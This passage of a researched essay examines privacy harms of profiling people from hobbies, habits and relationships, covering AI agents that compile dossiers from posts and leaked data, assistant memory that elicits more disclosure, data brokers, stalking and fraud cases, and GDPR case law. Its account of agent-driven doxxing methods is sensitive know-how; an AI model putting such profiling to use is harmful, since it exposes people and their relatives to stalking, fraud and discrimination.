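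Other findings concerned relatives. One dossier revealed that a volunteer had a family connection to a senior military officer, another that a volunteer had a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a third that a volunteer's father had gone missing years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. Unlike the volunteers, the relatives hadn't agreed to the investigation.

Besides posts, the agent used social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. It also guessed web addresses to find pages that a search engine might miss, and inferred time zones from the timestamps on people's programming work. One volunteer was certain that nobody had published their home address and assumed that the agent had deduced it. That is possible, but the agent may instead have found the address in leaked data.

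Almost all respondents (97%) found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or ruled out. In one dossier, the agent thought that a family cat's Facebook page belonged to the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a claim the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 13% of the false statements the researchers assessed could have caused serious harm. At these rates, a dossier of 300 statements would contain about nine false ones. One of those would probably be dangerous, and a reader who had just confirmed twenty accurate details would have little reason to doubt it.

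Planting false information didn't help much either. The researchers added decoys to the web for one volunteer, such as an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town on social media, and altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be planting false information deliberately. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by just 5%. This was a single test, but it fits Du and colleagues' finding that irrelevant comments barely reduce accuracy.

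Paleka and colleagues didn't release their agent, but companies are working on similar products. In September 2026, the facial recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that matches a face and then searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and accounts, as Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

### What a model knows without searching

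In Chen and colleagues' test, language models that couldn't search the web got almost nothing right about the 30 academics, although more has been published about them than about most people. This is some evidence against the worry that a model already has a profile of someone from training on huge amounts of web text.

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, give a more favourable picture of what models know. They built a tool called LMP2 that tests which value a model associates most strongly with a name, for any of 50 features such as eye colour or residence. They let 303 European Union residents try it on themselves with GPT-4o, choosing which features to look up. The participants judged 45% of the model's top guesses correct.

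The model did best on features with few possible answers. It guessed sex or gender correctly 94% of the time, sexual orientation 83%, native language 78% and eye colour 74%. It was worst at height, date of birth and weight, where a lucky guess is much less likely. As with the predictions from Facebook Likes, the 83% for sexual orientation is less alarming than it sounds, because most people are heterosexual.

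Staufer and Morehouse tested whether the model was just giving the most common answer. It was still fairly accurate for people with less common traits, such as blue eyes, so it wasn't only doing that. But a name often suggests where someone comes from, and that changes which eye colour or language is likely. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background judged 50% of the model's guesses correct, compared with 28% for other participants. Having a rare name made little difference. If the model had memorised facts about individuals, it should have done better on rare names, because fewer people share them.

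Memory may still play some part. Accuracy was 61% for features that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for the rest. But people are also more likely to have posted easily guessed facts, such as their native language, than harder ones, such as their weight. Participants themselves said what was true, and they mostly looked up basic demographic and physical features. Fewer than 3% checked a medical condition or a phone number, so the study provides little evidence about the most dangerous kinds of fact.

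Given only a name, GPT-4o seems to guess mostly what a stranger could. It becomes capable of serious investigation when someone connects it to a search engine and lets it search repeatedly.

### Assistants that remember

People also tell chat assistants things they wouldn't post in public. Staufer and Morehouse note that users paste medical records, payslips and personal stories into chats. They also note that people disclose health, financial and legal matters to chatbots even though they rate those conversations as more sensitive than email or social media. Someone who asks for help planning a week may mention a swim, a meeting on Sunday and a friend's bicycle shop in a single message. The company that runs the assistant often already has the user's name or email address, so it doesn't have to work out who wrote the message.

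Many assistants now keep notes between conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied whether these notes change what people say later. Its 300 simulated users each had 24 attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and disability, taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played each user in 80 conversations with an assistant.

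After every conversation, the assistant's model added a summary of it to a record. In one version of the experiment, the assistant could read the earlier summaries while it talked. In the other, it never consulted them. A model then inferred the 24 attributes from each record. Because both versions kept a full record, any difference had to come from how memory changed the conversations.

For all four assistant models tested, the record from the version with memory eventually revealed more than the record from the version without it, and the gap generally grew over time. Early on, memory sometimes reduced what the record revealed, because conversations were shorter when users didn't have to explain themselves again. Memory also improved the assistants' answers, which is why companies offer it.

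The extra disclosures came from a loop. In one of the simulated conversations, a user mentions changing shifts at work, and the summary records it. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. Users' opening messages stated an attribute about equally often with memory (21.2%) and without it (20.5%). In later messages, after the assistant had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. More than a third of the replies from assistants with memory brought up something from an earlier conversation, usually by assuming it was true.

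The loop also reinforces itself, because each disclosure gives the assistant more to bring up later. Between the 41st and 50th conversations, removing the assistant's references to an attribute cut first-time statements of that attribute from 58 to 37 per 1,000 attributes. Because of this feedback, removing the references reduced disclosure overall by about twice as much as their effect on a single reply would predict.

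Users can't easily keep an agent from learning about them. Correcting a wrong assumption reveals the right answer, and ignoring it leaves a false entry in the record, where it tends to stay. Refusing to discuss a subject also reveals information. Simulated users without health insurance declined to talk about insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured ones, and after a refusal the model became more likely to guess that a user was uninsured. Suppose 8% of users are uninsured, and 20% of them refuse to discuss insurance, compared with 6% of everyone else. A refusal then raises the probability that a user is uninsured from 8% to about 22%.

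Kaneko and colleagues worry that the record could leak when an assistant deals with outside services, or that someone could access it without permission. So far, the evidence comes mostly from conversations between language models. The 24 attributes don't include hobbies or religion, so the study doesn't measure how quickly an assistant would collect those. The researchers also ran a pilot with eight people, whom they told not to state any of their attributes. For all eight, the model inferred more new attributes when the assistant's memory was on.

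The most effective remedy in the study was to instruct the assistant not to state or assume anything about the user's attributes. This reduced what the record revealed to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the answers. Filtering what users said or anonymising the record lost much of that improvement. However, the level without memory is still well above zero, because the assistant accumulates notes even if it never looks at them.

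## Why a profile made of harmless facts can do harm

A profile of Nadine could sit in a database for years without affecting her. It hurts her when somebody acts on it, perhaps for a purpose its compiler never had in mind.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, studied nine companies that collect and sell information about consumers. Its report, *Data Brokers* (2014), gives the example of a broker putting someone in a group called "Biker Enthusiasts". A motorcycle dealer who buys the list can send that person a discount coupon, but an insurer who buys it might conclude that the person takes risks. Similarly, a maker of sugar-free food could offer discounts to people in the group "Diabetes Interest", while an insurer could rate them as more expensive to cover.

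The FTC's insurer example was hypothetical, but a real case involving driving habits came later. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting precise locations and details such as hard braking and late-night driving from millions of cars, and selling them to consumer reporting agencies. According to the FTC, insurers used the resulting reports to set premiums and refuse cover. General Motors settled, and an order that became final in January 2026 bars it from giving such data to those agencies for five years.

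It is hard to find out who holds an entry in a profile or where it came from. The nine brokers in the 2014 study got most of their data from other brokers, and seven of them supplied data to each other. One of the nine had 3,000 categories for nearly every consumer in the United States.

An interest can also stand in for a trait such as race. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) describes earlier research which found that an advertiser could, without mentioning race, exclude people interested in the site Blacknews.com, many of whom were probably Black.

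### Finding, deceiving and exposing people

The FTC warned that "people search" websites, which sell addresses and other details about named people, can help stalkers and can expose domestic violence victims, prosecutors and public officials to retaliation. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator, and her husband at their home. According to federal court papers, the man charged with the killings had notebooks listing 11 services for finding people's addresses.

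Details such as hobbies and religion can help a stalker find someone even when their address is secret. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who takes someone's workplace from LinkedIn and their gym visits from a sports app, and works out when and where they travel each day. Nadine might move to another town to escape a violent former partner and keep her new address off every register. But if he knows that she swims before work and goes to a Quaker meeting on Sundays, he may have only one pool and one meeting house to watch. To avoid being found this way, she would have to give up her exercise and her faith.

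Fraudsters can use the same details. Nadine would probably ignore a stranger who offered her money, but she might well answer a message about a rare radio valve that mentioned Paul's shop. The FTC also pointed out that a long record of someone's habits could help an identity thief guess that person's passwords and security answers.

Chen and colleagues measured how much a profile adds to persuasion. For each of 30 volunteers, they generated job recommendations, product recommendations and titles for online posts, half of them using a profile that their software had compiled. The volunteers chose the ones they found most attractive or persuasive without knowing which were which. They preferred the profile-based versions to those written with no knowledge of them 90% of the time for jobs and 87% of the time for products and titles. Choosing an appealing headline is very different from falling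 for a scam, so this is only indirect evidence about fraud, but it suggests that a scammer who knows about someone's hobbies has an advantage.

Sometimes publishing a profile is enough to cause harm. In July 2021 a senior priest resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, shortly before The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that he had regularly used the gay dating app Grindr and visited gay bars. The Pillar had obtained commercially available location records from phone apps. The records had no names, but one phone kept appearing at the conference's headquarters and staff residence, at meetings the priest attended, and at his family's lake house. The Pillar used this pattern to identify the phone as his, and the rest of its records exposed his private life.

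The priest's case was not the only one. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent at least $4 million on app data to identify priests who used gay dating apps, and had shared its findings with bishops. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentions his case alongside those of women whose location data revealed visits to reproductive health clinics.

### Scores and prices

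Most people in a broker's database are more likely to get a slightly worse offer, and never learn why, than to be stalked or attract a journalist's interest. The FTC found in 2014 that some brokers sold marketing scores, which rank people by, for example, how likely they are to buy something. Someone with a low score might see only advertisements for expensive credit, or get poorer service, and couldn't improve a score they didn't know about.

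Companies can also use profiles to set prices. In January 2025 FTC staff published early findings from a study of firms that help retailers charge customers different amounts, using information such as location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a retailer identifies a shopper as a new parent and therefore shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. The shopper could end up paying more because of a fact they might not mind anyone knowing.

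Governments score people too. In 2024 the human rights organisation Amnesty International described "Really Single", an algorithm the Danish benefits agency used to find people who had wrongly claimed to live alone. It looked for signs such as an "unusual" living pattern, which Amnesty complained nobody had clearly defined. A claimant recovering from an operation might well fit if a friend stayed with her for two months. In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems, arguing that they discriminate and can mislead (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026).

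A ban would also stop systems that catch real fraud, and officials who rely on instinct can discriminate too. But an official who suspects Nadine of lying can ask her who Paul is. If the suspicion comes from a score, she can explain only if the agency tells her that the score exists and what went into it.

### When the profile is wrong

An inaccurate profile can also do harm. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared the labels data brokers had attached to web users with what those users said about themselves in a survey panel.

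| Broker's label | Correct | Expected if chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 42% | 50% |
| Male, aged 25 to 54 | 24% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 11% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 26% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 73% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82% | 48% |

On average, an advertiser looking for men would have done better by choosing people at random than by using the labels. Neumann and colleagues suspect that shared computers are part of the reason, since the labels were right 51% of the time in households without children and 37% in households with them. The comparison with random choice assumes that half of the panel's members were men. If more women than men had joined, the shortfall would be smaller.

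Brokers did much better with interests, although the test was easy. Anyone who played, followed or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sport, and anyone who wanted to travel even once counted as interested in travel. A broker that labelled everyone as interested in sport would have been right two thirds of the time. We can therefore learn very little from the results about whether brokers could identify the few people with a rare hobby, such as repairing old radios.

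In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed controlled advertisements to 183 American volunteers and asked them how accurate the data brokers' information about them was. The volunteers said at least 40% of the attributes that brokers had supplied were "not at all accurate". Some volunteers' profiles had far more errors than others, and even financial information was often wrong.

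Both audits are several years old, but Neumann has since told The Record that audiences based on third-party cookies, the small files that track people from site to site, are still often inaccurate and sometimes barely better than chance. Search Engine Land, a marketing news site, reported on a small study in which up to a third of the interests Facebook assigned to people were wrong, but cautioned that the study's criteria for a correct interest were unclear. *Measuring Biases in a Data Brokers Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, 2022) confirmed earlier evidence that brokers hold less data on people in poorer counties. People there may get less unwanted advertising, but they may also find it harder to prove who they are to companies that check identities against brokers' files.

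Inaccurate data stay on the market because they can still make money. A columnist in the trade publication AdExchanger explains that a mailing list of "motorcycle enthusiasts" can pay off even if only 15% of the people on it love motorcycles. Suppose 3% of the population ride. A list of 1,000 names with 150 riders has five times as many riders as a random list would, so a dealer gains by buying it. But if an insurer raised the premiums of everybody on the list, 850 people would pay more because of a hobby they don't have. The dealer has no reason to correct the list, and the 850 don't know they are on it.

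More accurate lists would help those 850 people but not the 150 riders, who would still pay more because of what they do at weekends. People can also rarely correct the lists. Of the four brokers in the FTC's study that sold tools for checking identity or detecting fraud, only one let people correct their records. Someone wrongly flagged by such a tool may be refused a purchase or a loan without learning why, and it can happen again. Even finding the companies is difficult. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) found that 71.7% of the data brokers it examined had not registered with any government authority.

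Accurate measurements can also lead to wrong conclusions. In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that it had collected data on people's movements through their phones and used it to judge their driving. According to the complaint, a passenger in a taxi that braked hard could be recorded as a bad driver.

AI agents may reduce this kind of error. About 8% of the facts that Chen and colleagues' software found about 30 volunteers were wrong, and Paleka and colleagues found that about 3% of the statements in the dossiers they checked were false. The old audits are therefore a poor guide to what a determined investigator can now learn, but they are still reasonable evidence about the cheap labels that companies buy in bulk.

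### Whether gathering facts is itself a wrong

All of these harms depend on somebody misusing the profile or getting it wrong. A stronger claim is that compiling the profile can wrong Nadine even if nothing else happens.

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), Daniel Solove listed aggregation, the combining of facts about a person, as a privacy problem of its own. He argued that isolated facts reveal little about someone, but many together form a portrait. People expect limits on what others know about them, and aggregation upsets that expectation. The portrait may also mislead, because it leaves out the circumstances behind each fact. FTC commissioner Julie Brill made a similar complaint in *Statement of Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014), writing that data brokers combine facts into "a narrative about our past, present and even our future lives".

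Nadine's posts about radios show that she owns a collection, and some old sets are valuable. Her swimming app shows that she is out at seven every weekday morning. On Solove's account, she loses something even if no burglar ever sees both facts, because she reasonably assumed that the other hobbyists she told about her radios would learn little else about her.

But friends combine facts about a person too. Paul knows about the radios, the swimming and the Quaker meeting, and has probably drawn some conclusions about her that she would not enjoy hearing. Nobody thinks he has wronged her, so knowing a great deal about a person can't be enough to wrong them.

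Another argument is that the effort of gathering scattered facts protects people's privacy. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman whose family company was said to have links with organised crime. The arrests and convictions on such a record are usually already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold it. The justices saw a vast difference between records that someone might find through a diligent search and a computerised summary in one place, and held that people have an interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered information.

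Nadine's friendship with Paul has this kind of protection. Anyone in town could learn of it from a caption on his shop's website, a wedding guest list and a few photographs, but hardly anyone would bother. Software that can do the search for a few dollars removes that protection without making any new fact public.

It is fair to ask why the law should protect the inconvenience of searching courthouse files. The filing systems weren't designed to safeguard privacy, and the same obscurity also protects people with something to hide from those with a good reason to ask, such as a tenant looking into a landlord. The Supreme Court gave a narrow answer. The law under which the journalists had applied exists to let citizens see what their government is doing, and they would learn little about that from a private person's criminal record.

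Courts have gone furthest in recognizing this harm in cases about routines. Intelligence agencies had long refused to release harmless-looking documents because an enemy might piece them together, an idea known as the mosaic theory. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court applied this idea to a suspect whose car the police had tracked by GPS for four weeks. The judges reasoned that a passer-by could have seen any one journey but would not see all of them, and that a month of journeys shows what someone does repeatedly and what they never do, which can reveal whether they go to church every week or drink heavily.

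If a police officer follows Nadine to the pool once, he learns that she went swimming. If he tracks her for a month, he learns that she goes regularly and can notice when she stops, which might suggest an injury or illness.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 for a different reason, that the police had trespassed by attaching a device to the car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled five to four that police conduct a search, which generally requires a warrant, when they obtain seven days or more of a phone's location records. The majority relied on how much such records reveal about a person's life, but didn't adopt the mosaic theory by name. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had objected in 2012 that the theory gives police no clear way to know when permissible observation becomes a search. Seven days is one answer, but the court gave little reason for choosing seven over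 five. These rulings also restrict only governments, so they would not have stopped The Pillar.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, best explains why Paul is different from a data broker. In her view, information always moves within a social setting, and each setting has its own expectations about who may pass on what. Chen and colleagues, who build on her work, define a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

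Nadine's Quaker meeting prints her name in its newsletter because she makes the tea, and sends the newsletter to its members. If a broker scans the newsletter and sells a list of Quakers to an employer who dislikes pacifists, the information about Nadine is the same, but the recipient and the terms on which it is shared have changed. She can object to the sale without being secretive about her religion.

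Chen and colleagues found a similar complaint on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A university had published articles celebrating a student's competition wins, which gave the student's class and photograph although the student had objected. Anyone could later find the articles by searching for a name and a region, and use the details for other purposes. The post received more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments. Helplessness was the most common feeling in the comments, and some people described harassment.

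One weakness of contextual integrity is that expectations change. If everyone comes to assume that strangers will look them up, the theory might seem to justify the practice. Nissenbaum replies that existing expectations get only the benefit of the doubt, and that a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. This is sensible, but people who disagree about those purposes will also disagree about whether the flow violates privacy.

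### Facts that are already public

One objection applies to all four arguments. Nadine posted about her radios on an open forum, and her meeting published the newsletter. If anyone may read each page, it seems strange to call it wrong to read them all and remember what they say. Biographers and investigative reporters do this routinely. The US Supreme Court gave the objection legal weight in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. Drug companies were using these profiles of doctors' habits to plan sales visits, and the majority treated creating and sharing information as a form of speech.

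The objection is decisive against any rule that forbids people to look things up. It is a weaker defence of the finished profile, because the profile usually includes conclusions that nobody published. For example, Chen and colleagues' software inferred a volunteer's weekly journey, family home and income from posts about cafés and restaurants, though the volunteer had published none of those details.

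The objection also assumes that people know what they are giving away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments written by a language model, each chosen because it revealed one of eight traits, and asked which traits an AI could infer. Participants recognised the right trait 48% of the time, against 40% for random answers. They did worst on occupation, at 21%. One comment mentioned that people respected the writer more for "driving them around" after the writer turned 30, from which a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver.

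The researchers then told the participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that an AI could no longer infer that trait. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Participants mostly rephrased the sentence and left the clue in place. ChatGPT, given the same task, succeeded half the time. The comments were artificial, and people may understand their own writing better than a stranger's. Even so, it seems unreasonable to say that somebody has agreed to reveal her job when she couldn't see that she was revealing it and couldn't have prevented it even if warned.

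The objection is partly right. If Nadine writes under her own name that she is a Quaker, she can't complain when a neighbour remembers it, but she has a much stronger complaint if a company infers her politics from it and sells the result.

### Profiles that people want

Profiles also benefit people. According to the FTC, brokers' products help stop fraudsters from impersonating people, let small businesses reach customers they couldn't otherwise find, and reunite old classmates. Many people would rather see advertisements for things they like. In Chen and colleagues' persuasion test, the volunteers also preferred recommendations based on their own profiles by a wide margin.

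Some of these benefits don't require the whole profile, though. A bank can confirm Nadine's identity from her past addresses, and gains nothing from knowing about her radios. Facts about hobbies and habits mostly help advertisers target their ads, and Neumann and colleagues concluded that the audiences brokers sell often cost advertisers more than they brought in, except when the advertising space was expensive. Their data predate current language models, which may have improved the targeting.

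Chatbots that remember their users offer a clearer benefit. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their own conversations, on subjects such as their interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. It also showed them which messages each conclusion was based on. Each participant rated about 12 conclusions, half of which they picked themselves and half of which the software picked as the most sensitive. Their comfort averaged 4 out of 5. Most felt more interest than distress, and one compared the experience to reading a journal.

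This was a small group, and people who hand their chat history to researchers are probably less worried about privacy than average. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion the tool drew about them. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7 out of 5, for conclusions that felt both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant, whom the tool described as possibly isolated, didn't dispute the description but was upset that the tool had been able to tell.

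Mistakes also made people uncomfortable. Of the 215 conclusions, 22 were wrong and uncomfortable, compared with 15 that were accurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

### What people say about profiling

Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to imagine a stranger investigating them in six situations, including dating, online gaming and getting to know the neighbours. Participants found it more intrusive when the stranger combined several sources than when he drew a conclusion from one. But they disagreed about whether profiling someone from public information was an invasion of privacy, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "very severe".

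The participants also rated how sensitive each kind of information was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Kind of information | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Health | 7.0 |
| Finances | 7.0 |
| Location and home address | 6.9 |
| Relationships | 6.5 |
| Personality, values and beliefs | 5.8 |
| Hobbies, daily activities, travel and spending | 4.8 |
| Awards and achievements | 3.1 |

By these ratings, Nadine's friendship with Paul is more sensitive than her faith, and both are more sensitive than her radios and her swimming. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful. An average of 7.0 is possible only if almost all 60 people gave the highest rating, and the researchers write that most categories scored between 4 and 5, but only five of their 17 averages fall in that range. They also recruited through academic networks, and about 69% of the participants were men. The order is plausible, but it applies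 to each kind of information alone. The software deduced the volunteer's income and weekly journey from hobbies and daily activities, which rank near the bottom.

Wang and colleagues found opinion divided as well. After learning what an AI could infer from the four comments they had seen, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% were not concerned about any. Their concern hardly varied with the trait inferred, whether income or place of birth. The comments were about invented people, which probably made participants less concerned.

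In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) had 262 people use an imitation social network for at least five minutes, then offered to show them what GPT-4o could infer from their activity. The model guessed their gender correctly 78% of the time, although most had described themselves as protective of their data. Of the 218 who accepted the offer, some were impressed, others were "freaked out", and several were pleased that the model had thought them younger than they were. Afterwards, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online.

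People seem to care most about who receives the information. Monteiro and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be with different parties using the same conclusions about them. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the company that ran the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. One participant said she had weighed the intrusion against the help she got with her emails and accepted it, but she had accepted it from the chatbot company, not from advertisers.

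## How privacy law classifies soft attributes and inferences

The people in these studies cared a good deal about who would use inferences about them. Privacy laws instead focus mostly on the type of information, which legislators have classified in three main ways.

Some laws list identifiers, like the 18 that an American hospital must delete from a record under HIPAA. California's first data breach law, passed in 2002, similarly required companies to warn people if a leak exposed their names together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number and its password. Other laws cover any information about a person whom somebody could identify. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Many laws, including the GDPR, also list sensitive kinds of information that get extra protection.

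| Fact about Nadine | HIPAA's list of identifiers | GDPR's identifiability test | GDPR's list of sensitive kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs old radios | Not on it | Personal data | Not on it |
| Swims every weekday morning | Not on it | Personal data | Not on it, unless the routine reveals something about her health |
| Goes to a Quaker meeting | Not on it | Personal data | On it |
| Is friends with Paul | Not on it, though a relative's name would be | Personal data about both of them | Not on it, unless the friendship reveals something like sexual orientation |

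The identifiability column assumes that whoever holds the facts could work out that they describe Nadine. If so, the identifiability test covers all four facts, but it treats her radios and her religion alike. The list of sensitive kinds of data distinguishes between them but gives no extra protection to her swimming, which may be the most dangerous of the four facts if a violent former partner is looking for her.

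### Personal data and profiling in the EU

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is or could be identified, directly or indirectly, and this includes information about hobbies. In 2003 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had made web pages about her colleagues. The pages mentioned their jobs and hobbies, and one woman's injured foot. The court held, under the GDPR's predecessor, that Lindqvist had processed personal data and that the injury was health data. She couldn't rely on the exemption for purely personal activities, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. Paul could rely on it if he only kept Nadine's birthday and swimming times in his phone.

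Posts under a nickname are harder to classify. Under Recital 26, one of the GDPR's explanatory notes, organisations should consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify the writer, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the technology available. Powar and Beresford read this as requiring risk management, because nobody could list every outsider and everything they might know. Most national regulators ask organisations to reduce the risk of re-identification to an acceptable level, but the regulators' former joint working party wanted organisations to eliminate it.

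On the more lenient view, whether a file counts as personal data depends partly on how much it costs to identify the people in it. A company that held Hacker News posts in 2015 could reasonably have called them anonymous. That claim would be hard to defend now that Lermen and colleagues have identified some of the writers for a few dollars each, even though the posts haven't changed.

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, especially to analyse or predict things like their health, economic situation, interests, behaviour or movements. That definition fits soft attributes well, and it covers both right and wrong predictions. The GDPR doesn't forbid profiling in general, but a company needs a legal ground for it. That ground may be the person's consent, or the company's own "legitimate interests" if the person's interests don't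 override them. The company must also tell people about the profiling and stop using a profile for direct marketing if the person objects.

Article 22 gives people stronger rights over decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the CJEU held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision when the lender relies on it heavily. A coupon for radio valves has no comparably serious effect, so Nadine would have only the weaker rights against most of the companies that profile her.

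### When ordinary facts reveal sensitive ones

Article 9 forbids organisations to process special-category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This category includes data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Another exception to the ban lets a religious body process data about its own members, provided it doesn't disclose the data to outsiders without consent. Nadine's Quaker meeting can therefore print her name in a newsletter for members, but needs her agreement before putting the newsletter on an open website.

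Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't list hobbies, habits or friendships, but in three judgments between 2022 and 2024 the CJEU ruled that it covers some of them because of what they reveal.

The earliest case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where heads of organisations that received public money had to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A spouse's name isn't on the list of special categories, but readers can usually infer something about both partners' sexual orientation from it.

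Article 9 refers to data "revealing" someone's religion or politics but to data "concerning" their health or sex life, which might mean that a deduction about sex life doesn't count. The court rejected that reading, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that reveal a person's state of health, and also because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. Publishing the spouse's name therefore counted as processing special-category data. When assessing the seriousness of the intrusion, the court noted that the published details could together give a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life, a point close to Solove's complaint about aggregation.

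Case C-252/21 concerned habits. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta collecting information about its users' visits to other companies' websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. The CJEU (2023) held that when a site or app relates to a special category, such as religion, collecting and linking a visit is processing special-category data if it allows such information to be revealed, whether about the user or someone else. Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*, a law firm's summary, adds that neither the company's purpose nor the accuracy of the information matters.

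The same judgment limits when people lose protection under Article 9's exception for data they have "manifestly made public". The court ruled that visiting a website doesn't make the visit public in this sense. Pressing a "Like" or "Share" button does so only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see that activity.

In Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, the court held that customers' order details for medicines were health data, even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. A German pharmacist had sold the medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because he hadn't obtained customers' explicit consent to process health data. Only pharmacies may sell these medicines, but they need no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for a relative or just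 in case. One of the court's advocates general, who advise the judges, had considered the link to anyone's health too uncertain.

These judgments don't settle how strong a clue has to be. A spouse's name is very strong evidence of sexual orientation, and a person who orders a medicine usually wants to treat something. Most of the clues in the Facebook study were far weaker. Liking Britney Spears, for example, shifted the model's estimate of a man's sexual orientation only slightly, too little to reveal it. In the earlier example of a product that people with a condition buy five times as often as others, a purchase raises the probability of the condition only from 2% to 9%. If clues that weak were enough, ordinary supermarket receipts would count as health data.

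The British regulator, which applies a nearly identical text, suggests a workable limit in its guidance. Ordinary data becomes special-category data when it supports a reasonably certain inference, or when an organisation deliberately makes a guess from it to treat someone differently. Other possible inferences and educated guesses don't change its category. Under that approach, Target could treat its receipts as ordinary data, but its pregnancy scores would be health data. The guidance doesn't bind the CJEU, whose statements about probability could support a stricter rule.

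### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, came close to proposing the opposite. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. Traits deduced through profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have qualified automatically, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Package* by the law firm Gibson Dunn. In the examples from Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the statement "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, while a pattern of visits to a health clinic would have lost it.

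The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gave an example of how this could affect an employee. A courier company tracks its staff's phones, notices that one employee regularly goes to a health clinic at lunchtime, and infers that the person is ill. Under the draft, the company could have stored the inference without special protection and used it in promotion decisions.

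The Commission removed this change before publishing the package on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published proposal did include a change to Article 4(1). Information would be personal data only for an organisation that could itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission presented this as a clarification of existing case law, with some basis, since the CJEU had held in 2025 that pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in every case.

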